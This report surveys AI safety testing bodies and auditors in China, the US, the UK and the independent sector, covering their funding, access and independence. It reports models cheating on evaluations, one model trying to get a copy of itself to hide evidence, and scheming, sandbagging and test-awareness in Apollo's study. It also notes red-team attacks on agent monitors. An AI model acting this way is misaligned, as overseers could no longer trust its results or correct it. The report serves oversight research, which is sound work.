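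Companies reaffirmed the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, in a version with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not take part in this second round and could still keep releasing models, which shows the weakness of a voluntary scheme.

### A new benchmark from the same ministry

In July 2026, another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build its own benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre argued existing frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance and the industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance.

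The centre plans to evaluate models for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system many varied inputs to see what breaks it. They will look for hallucinations, data leaks and vulnerability to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

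The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard. This match and the emphasis on compliance suggest that the new benchmark may largely help companies meet existing requirements. It could still improve on filing, where each company writes its own questions, if every company had to take the same test. None of the six dimensions specifically covers hacking ability or resistance to human control, though the centre could include some tests of these under value alignment.

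China already had several benchmarks, but CAICT had complained in January 2026 that the industry had no authoritative, unified system of safety tests. Institutions used different methods, data and measures, so their results were hard to compare. A new benchmark will add to that problem unless it replaces some of the others or shares their methods. MIIT may be moving towards a common approach, since CAICT's sycophancy test in November referred to a 2026 evaluation framework for the ministry's whole sector.

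### Why China's safety institute does not test models

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is China's counterpart to UK AISI for foreign governments. In Chinese it is called a research network, which is a better description than "association". Its eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

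CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and does not test models itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces this to the politics of its creation. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute. Setting up CnAISDA as a network let the government bring established experts together without choosing one group. It also let China take part in international discussions without placing binding frontier safety requirements on its own developers.

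The network had little capacity to do more. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget. Its legal status was also unclear. DigiChina found no clear sign at the launch that the network was a government office, though some members belonged to ministries and the state supervised all of them. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission later confirmed that the government backed it.

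The members therefore still do the testing. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have all evaluated models for problems ranging from damage to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has come closest to the kind of testing that the British and American institutes do. It is a government-backed research institution whose main purpose, according to IAPS, is to support the Chinese AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks and evaluated Chinese and foreign models against it. They examined dangers that Chinese testers had seldom studied, including strategic deception, AI that carries out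 research on its own, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They used Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI had released.

The laboratory can choose difficult subjects because it is a research body, but it cannot make developers act on its findings. Like CAICT, it depends on the state and has a stake in the industry's success.

CnAISDA has since become more involved in the technical side of evaluation, at least as a host. In July 2026, it organised a closed-door session in Shanghai for more than 70 participants from China and abroad, including delegation members from Britain and the United States. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, presented work on automated testing of frontier models and called for reproducible evaluations. A researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability. In *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on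 "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted the event, still described CnAISDA as a platform for dialogue and cooperation.

### Testing an industry and promoting it

The ministry's institutes have real strengths. CAICT has the technical staff to build a large test of coding models, and it runs a database to which security companies and independent hackers can report flaws in AI. It has also been unusually persistent. In mid-2025 it was publishing new results every quarter. By then, Ding found, the safety benchmark from SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese testing group, had gone about a year and a half without an update. Flames, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

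It also reaches companies that a foreign institute or small nonprofit might struggle to persuade. Members of the alliance know CAICT's staff, use its standards and need good relations with its parent ministry. These connections mean CAICT can spread a testing method through the industry faster than an outsider could, even without legal power to impose it.

The difficulty is that the ministry also wants the industry to grow. In August 2026, MIIT officials announced that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards to steer the sector towards "sound and orderly development". At the same press conference, a vice minister said companies were using AI at every stage from research and design to production and maintenance (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*). A ministry with both aims will favour tests that help businesses trust and buy AI, and has less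 reason to want one that might delay a leading Chinese model.

In its 2026 report, CAICT similarly calls for a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel" and treats unsolved safety problems as an obstacle to the technology's benefits. It thanked Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, among others, for their help. CAICT also publishes a yearly report on AI development that includes its own benchmark results on model capabilities. CCID, the other MIIT body in CnAISDA, has little history in AI safety and coordinates more than 20 industry organisations, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be in CnAISDA to represent development interests.

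The US has a similar conflict, since CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, also has an interest in the success of American companies. Promoting AI can be compatible with safety, because a ministry that wants banks and hospitals to adopt AI has good reason to find out how often models make things up. The conflict is sharper for dangers to people other than the customer, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, because a model can pose these dangers and still be commercially attractive.

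CAICT's results give some evidence of how it handles the conflict. It rated 11 of 15 models as medium or high risk and reported hallucination rates above 10% for every language model in one round, which an institute determined to flatter the industry would not have done. But most of this bad news concerns models in general, and developers seldom have to answer for a particular result. This could be because the ministry wants to protect Chinese companies, or because they would not volunteer otherwise. The developer of a model that does badly can usually release it without legal obstacles or public embarrassment.

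## Government institutes that test by agreement in the United States and Britain

Like CAICT, the American and British institutes cannot stop a release, and they can test a closed model only if the developer volunteers. The argument for accepting these limits is that a state needs its own expert testers, and that they learn more from a developer that cooperates than from one that does only what a rule requires.

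Governments have their clearest advantage over private auditors in tests that depend on secret information. Testing whether a model would help build a nuclear weapon requires people who can recognise correct answers, and most of them work for governments, so a private auditor could hardly do it alone. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for such help in a Top Secret environment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of planned American-Chinese talks on AI, describes this as the only classified testing of frontier models that the US government had run on an ongoing basis. The agency and Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that pick out dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method with other developers.

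Public funding also removes the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays for testing, and it lets an institute test, without a request, models such as Chinese ones that anyone can download.

Developers have given governments versions of their models that few outsiders see. When the American centre announced new agreements in May 2026, its parent body, NIST, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. A company has good reason to hesitate before giving such a model to a small nonprofit, which may not be able to protect it from theft. A government can offer secure premises and staff with security clearance, and it does not sell a rival product.

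Consent also lets testing start early. The American centre has tested unreleased models, whereas China's filing procedure begins when a company wants to open a service to the public. But developers can refuse testing, or agree to it and hand over less than the testers need. Events in 2026 showed that the American centre also depended on the White House's goodwill as much as on the companies'.

### How CAISI works

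CAISI has no dedicated statute. It originated in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department created it that November as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes him complaining that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

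The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and the centre's latest name is therefore the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI of any kind, so the new name does not mean that the centre now tests only machines cleverer than people.

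NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of human control. It also compares American systems with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for backdoors. The centre must represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards, which is an odd duty for a testing body. China's industry ministry similarly combines promotion and testing.

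CAISI's focus on unclassified testing weakens the argument that it can draw on secret knowledge, since the people who have that knowledge mostly work elsewhere. CAISI partly makes up for this by working with other agencies. Its May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, evaluators from other agencies can take part, and those agencies send experts to TRAINS, a taskforce that CAISI convenes. Asia Society concluded that CAISI has the regular contact with leading laboratories that the security agencies lack.

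Those agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. They built on earlier partnerships, which the two sides renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since the Biden years. NIST said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released. It did not name the models, so the figure shows that CAISI was testing regularly but not how thorough the tests were.

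The centre is short of money. It gets $10 million a year from Congress, and a loan from a government technology fund brought its total to about $15 million in 2026, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Its staff is small but strong, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models.

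Companies do not have to give CAISI their models or act on its findings. Other parts of the government can disregard its findings too. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before its parent department, Commerce, imposed the June export restrictions, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision. The decision emerged from a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI has modest leverage through government spending, because it has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the point of purchase.

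### How UK AISI works

The British government set up its institute inside its technology department, without an act of Parliament. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, and developers let it test their models voluntarily.

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times as many staff. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies some $80 million a year. Transformer, counting the loan, put British funding at almost six times CAISI's, or a little under $90 million.

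The difference shows in system cards, the documents that developers publish when they release a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is decent evidence that the British tests find useful things, but weaker evidence that the American tests do not, because developers choose what goes on their cards and CAISI's findings may have been secret or unpublished.

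UK AISI also seems to have more influence inside its government. It contributes to regulators' work and partners with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their computers.

### What a test looks like

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. Narrow tasks measure single skills at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself.

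One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to complete control, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers give the model a foothold in the network and a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. They let it try ten times and record how often it takes over the whole network and how many steps it completes on average. The average shows progress even when every attempt fails.

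Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but initially gave to only a limited group, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the British results on the blog AppSec Adventures, adds that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level narrow tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

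Three months later, the two institutes jointly ran the same range on a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The most capable American models, used for comparison, completed 28.5 steps on average, and the best two took over the network in six and seven of ten attempts. A model that succeeds half the time would succeed three times or fewer in about one in six series of ten attempts, so the rise from three to seven could be partly luck. The rise in average steps is more reliable because it also counts partial successes.

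NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the limits of the exercise. The simulated network has no defenders, models are not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. A success therefore shows that a model can take over a small, badly protected network once it has been given access. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the scores are a poor guide to what ordinary customers could do with the public versions.

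A developer learns the results in time to make changes, but it decides whether to make them. In the United States, NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of what the models can do. The public may learn about a test from the institute or from a system card, but neither institute has a general duty to publish. Results from the classified cyber tests that the White House ordered in June 2026 could be even less public, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides when developers and researchers may see them.

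### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April, the centre appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days later. Asia Society and Transformer linked the removal to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns.

In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation.

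On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to continue testing and share its findings inside the government. The White House did not cite the growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, though that is a respectable reason to hold some results back. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

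The first objections from Congress were mild. Only the Republican Ted Budd signed the Senate letter of 26 June. He supported giving the NSA a role and asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). The letter focused mainly on competition with China. Budd argued that open findings help American researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

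CAISI continued to publish. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint test of Kimi K3 came out six days later. NIST's list of the centre's work also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. The Associated Press exaggerated when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

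These publications assess only Chinese models. The written findings on Kimi K3 group the leading American models together and do not identify which one took over the network seven times. This resembles CAICT's habit of naming foreign models but not domestic ones. The June instruction may have changed less than it seemed to, however, because the models named on NIST's list from CAISI's first year under that name were also Chinese. The clearest exception on the list is an older pre-release test that the American and British institutes ran together when both were still called safety institutes.

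Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in those models (Khanna, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the missing reports, the deleted web page and the departures of two directors. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, to publish the results. American testers thus had a political content test too, but for the opposite fault from the one covered by China's filing standard.

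Fall was the second of those directors. The letter cited reports that the White House had pushed him out, but the Commerce Department confirmed his departure in July as a resignation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department made Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, acting head. Nobody had taken the post permanently by November.

Control of CAISI meanwhile moved towards the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would transfer there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. When the Associated Press described the informal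 reporting line a month later, the White House did not answer its specific questions, but replied that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would keep the United States in the lead.

The explanation about coordination has some merit. In the Mythos episode, the people who had tested the model had little say over what happened to it, and a direct line to the White House could change that. Some people told the Associated Press that it might also bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Both outcomes are possible, because an arrangement that gets findings to the president also gives the president's staff a say in what becomes public. Cairncross had already used his influence over CAISI to stop its reports, which makes the critics'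 fear more credible.

### Whether the British institute is freer

On paper, UK AISI is hardly more independent than the American centre. It too belongs to a government department, and ministers can change its purpose without asking Parliament. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American centre, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using those models in public services.

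The British institute's leaders also have close ties to other parts of government. In mid-2026, Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was the prime minister's adviser on AI. The interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. If CAISI's informal line to the White House threatens its independence, Leung's advisory role may threaten the British institute's independence too. Transformer describes the same connections as a source of influence.

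People move between the laboratories and both institutes. Leung worked at OpenAI before joining UK AISI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christiano's path to CAISI was similar. Governments hire such people because they know how developers build and test models. But they may share their former colleagues' blind spots, the danger that Kalkar and colleagues describe, or hope to return to the laboratories. Burns's removal shows a different problem, since his ties to a former employer made him politically unacceptable before he could produce any results.

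The two institutes differ in what the public has seen of their findings. UK AISI reported by name on Mythos Preview, an American model that most people could not yet use, and said that no earlier model had managed such an attack. British findings also appeared in American developers' system cards in the same summer that the White House restricted CAISI's reports. This counts in UK AISI's favour, though its Mythos Preview result confirmed what Anthropic wanted people to believe, since the company was advertising the model's hacking skill as its reason for limiting access.

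Being outside the United States probably helps UK AISI as well. The strongest models it tests come from American companies, and a British minister has less reason than an American one to protect those companies, although Britain does want their investment. But UK AISI's access is also less secure, because it depends on another country. As worded, the June restrictions on foreign nationals' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covered its staff.

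Setting an institute's duties in law would protect it better than a minister's support. In Congress, a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A bipartisan draft would authorise $100 million. On 13 October, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds asked the White House to give the centre the budget and expertise to keep pace with the companies. They also wanted qualified outside testers to work alongside the government's, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Writing CAISI's duties into law would make it harder for a White House to silence or dissolve the centre, but a developer could still refuse to hand over its model.

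## Independent auditors who work with the developer's permission

Independent auditors, like CAISI and UK AISI, cannot force a developer to hand over a model. They also lack a government's secure premises and secret knowledge. Their supporters see an advantage in the fact that no minister appoints their directors and no official can order them to pause their reports, as American officials reportedly told CAISI to do in June 2026.

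Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for private auditing. They write that most governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep up with new kinds of model. They also want to avoid concentrating power in governments, which will already control regulation, enforcement and national security policy. Private audits would spread oversight of AI among institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways. Governments would still supervise the auditors.

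An independent auditor can also specialize in a single danger. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe several that do. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR measures how much work a model can do by itself, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity.

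An independent auditor also does not have to take a country's side. CAISI has a duty to represent American interests, whereas METR advises the European AI Office, works with UK AISI and has published reports on American and Chinese models. An auditor that works with several developers can also compare their safeguards and help those with weaker ones catch up.

Developers describe the job more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says outside assessors can confirm that a developer's own tests are sound, check its safety claims with independent methods, and add skills or staff that it lacks. None of these functions includes judging whether the developer was right to release the model.

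### How METR works

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation at the end of 2023.

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. METR lists foundations, individuals and UK AISI among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It therefore has some ties to governments, though UK AISI is only one of many donors. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, several times what CAISI had available to spend that year.

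METR's founder, Barnes, explained that it needs the money to hire people who might otherwise work at the frontier laboratories. It does accept what it calls a significant amount of free use of the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its costs would rise if a company ended this free use, but losing early access would do more harm because METR could no longer test that company's models before release.

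METR's position used to be even weaker. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

The need for permission affects which models METR examines. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the company took part each time. METR wrote the other three without the developers' participation. They cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download. None of the 15 reports covers a closed model whose developer did not take part.

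### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, is an example of testing before release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks and supplied a guide to setting up its agent software.

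METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The attempt largely failed because the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

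METR estimated the time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR (2026) considered none of these figures robust.

METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so although the conclusion may well be right, it depended partly on the developer's own data.

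METR concentrated on the model's abilities rather than on whether its goals matched OpenAI's intentions, because it thought limited ability was still the main protection against catastrophe. OpenAI shared reports of the model's misconduct inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents and passed them on. But if a successor had seemed better behaved, METR could not have told whether it had improved or had learned to escape the monitoring. Telling the difference would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which a test before release does not provide.

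METR wrote its report under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. OpenAI and METR informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

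### Closer access at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the dangers from its models are low, and METR reviews them. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe arising from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible. But it suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the results. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

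METR staff also tested safeguards directly. In March, one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) still worked under the old terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

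Anthropic had announced METR's new employee-like access five days earlier, saying it wanted to be publicly accountable for decisions that rest on information it cannot publish. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition but relies on Anthropic for access.

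The first results followed on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could now redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that was most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

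The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Deep access let METR compare Anthropic's public report with its private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public report put the speed-up in research at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the company was to a factor of two unless someone who had seen both versions told them.

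METR had to leave out more as it saw more:

| METR's report in 2026 | What METR saw | What the developer could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Block conclusions based on non-public information | Requested no change that METR considered a problem |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto or redact the review | Made no redactions |
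| Research speed-up, November | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |

The November terms are better because METR can tell readers that something is missing. But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgement instead of the company's.

### Apollo Research and scheming

Apollo Research studies scheming, which is harder to measure than ability because a model that schemes well would hide it. Its best-known joint study with OpenAI is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, from September 2025. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini learned to read a set of rules against covert action and reason about them before acting. Apollo then put the models in situations where they could gain by withholding information, underperforming on purpose or getting around supervision.

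Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief reduced covert actions. They could not establish how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

Apollo was both a research partner and a tester in this study, because the joint project developed the training and also measured it. A financial auditor could not do the equivalent for a client. The arrangement gave Apollo access to the models' raw reasoning. Without it, nobody could have noticed that the models suspected they were being tested.

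### Why audit a whole company

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit think tank co-founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, has the most detailed plan for turning such work into a profession. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that AVERI wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a large auditor.

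AVERI's funders include foundations and several current and former employees of frontier companies, none of whom are current executives. METR would refuse donations from these employees. AVERI is also funded by the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that would give audited models better terms, so it could profit if audits became common. No donor provides most of AVERI's budget.

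AVERI published its framework in January 2026 with co-authors from many other organisations, including METR and Apollo. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The framework's main claim is that auditors should examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the risk.

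Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it. An auditor might test the flagship product while a riskier version runs inside the company. The company might change the product after the audit, perhaps by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. Parts that are safe separately might be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might carry out a harmful task in small steps as an agent. The public product might also be well protected while thieves can steal the model's weights and run them without any safeguards.

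Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of how the company uses its chips can reveal signs of undisclosed training runs. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written safety policy or cut corners under pressure, which helps auditors judge how far to trust the company's documents.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The framework grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, because an audit at that level could still find that its safeguards are poor.

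| Level | Length | Example of a claim it can support | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Early to mid-2026 |
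| AAL-3, high | Several years | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company obeyed an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

An **AAL-1** audit covers one system. The auditors query several versions of it, read its reasoning, switch its filters on and off, and run private tests for dangerous abilities. They also interview key staff about how the company organises its safety work. They would notice if the model could write working attack code or if the company's documents plainly contradicted its policies. Because they trust most of what the company tells them, they would miss a hidden system or deliberate concealment. They would also miss an ability that takes unusual skill to draw out.

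**AAL-2** replaces much of that trust with evidence. The auditors see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, reports of past incidents and the full safety case (the company's structured argument that its system is safe). They repeat a sample of the company's tests, look for models that underperform on purpose, and check statistically that customers are using the model they audited. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but it would not reliably expose fraud, because the auditors still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is deceiving them.

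**AAL-3** gives the auditors full access to every model and the right to examine any process or decision. Several accredited firms work together over years, watch major decisions as the company makes them, and use automated monitoring to detect changes. Someone other than the company pays, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. Most concealment would fail, though a company might still succeed by corrupting the monitoring equipment or colluding with others. Brundage and colleagues estimate that audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

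Under **AAL-4**, auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do so. Separate teams would make unannounced inspections, test samples of hardware for tampering and rely on logs that nobody can secretly alter. Whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. The approach is based on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, which would probably require governments to take part.

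Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged that practice at the end of 2025 reached AAL-1 at best, and they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first examples. For its November 2026 assessment, METR had access that looks closer to AAL-2, but the assessment covered only the speed-up of research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

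In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, raises the more basic worry that the science cannot yet support talk of "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but an AI auditor with perfect access might prove that the company ran all its tests and still not know whether they measured the danger.

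AVERI partly accepts the point. Its staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. Brundage describes AEF-1 as only an early "bronze standard". A better standard would have to specify, for example, when auditors may see information about training and how to protect it.

### Giving outsiders access securely

Each outsider with access adds another way for secrets to leak, and METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

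The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, convened the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce to work on this problem. Its report draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts, including staff of frontier laboratories and evaluation organisations. Google supported the report, financially or otherwise. The report covers only closed models and excludes testing by government regulators.

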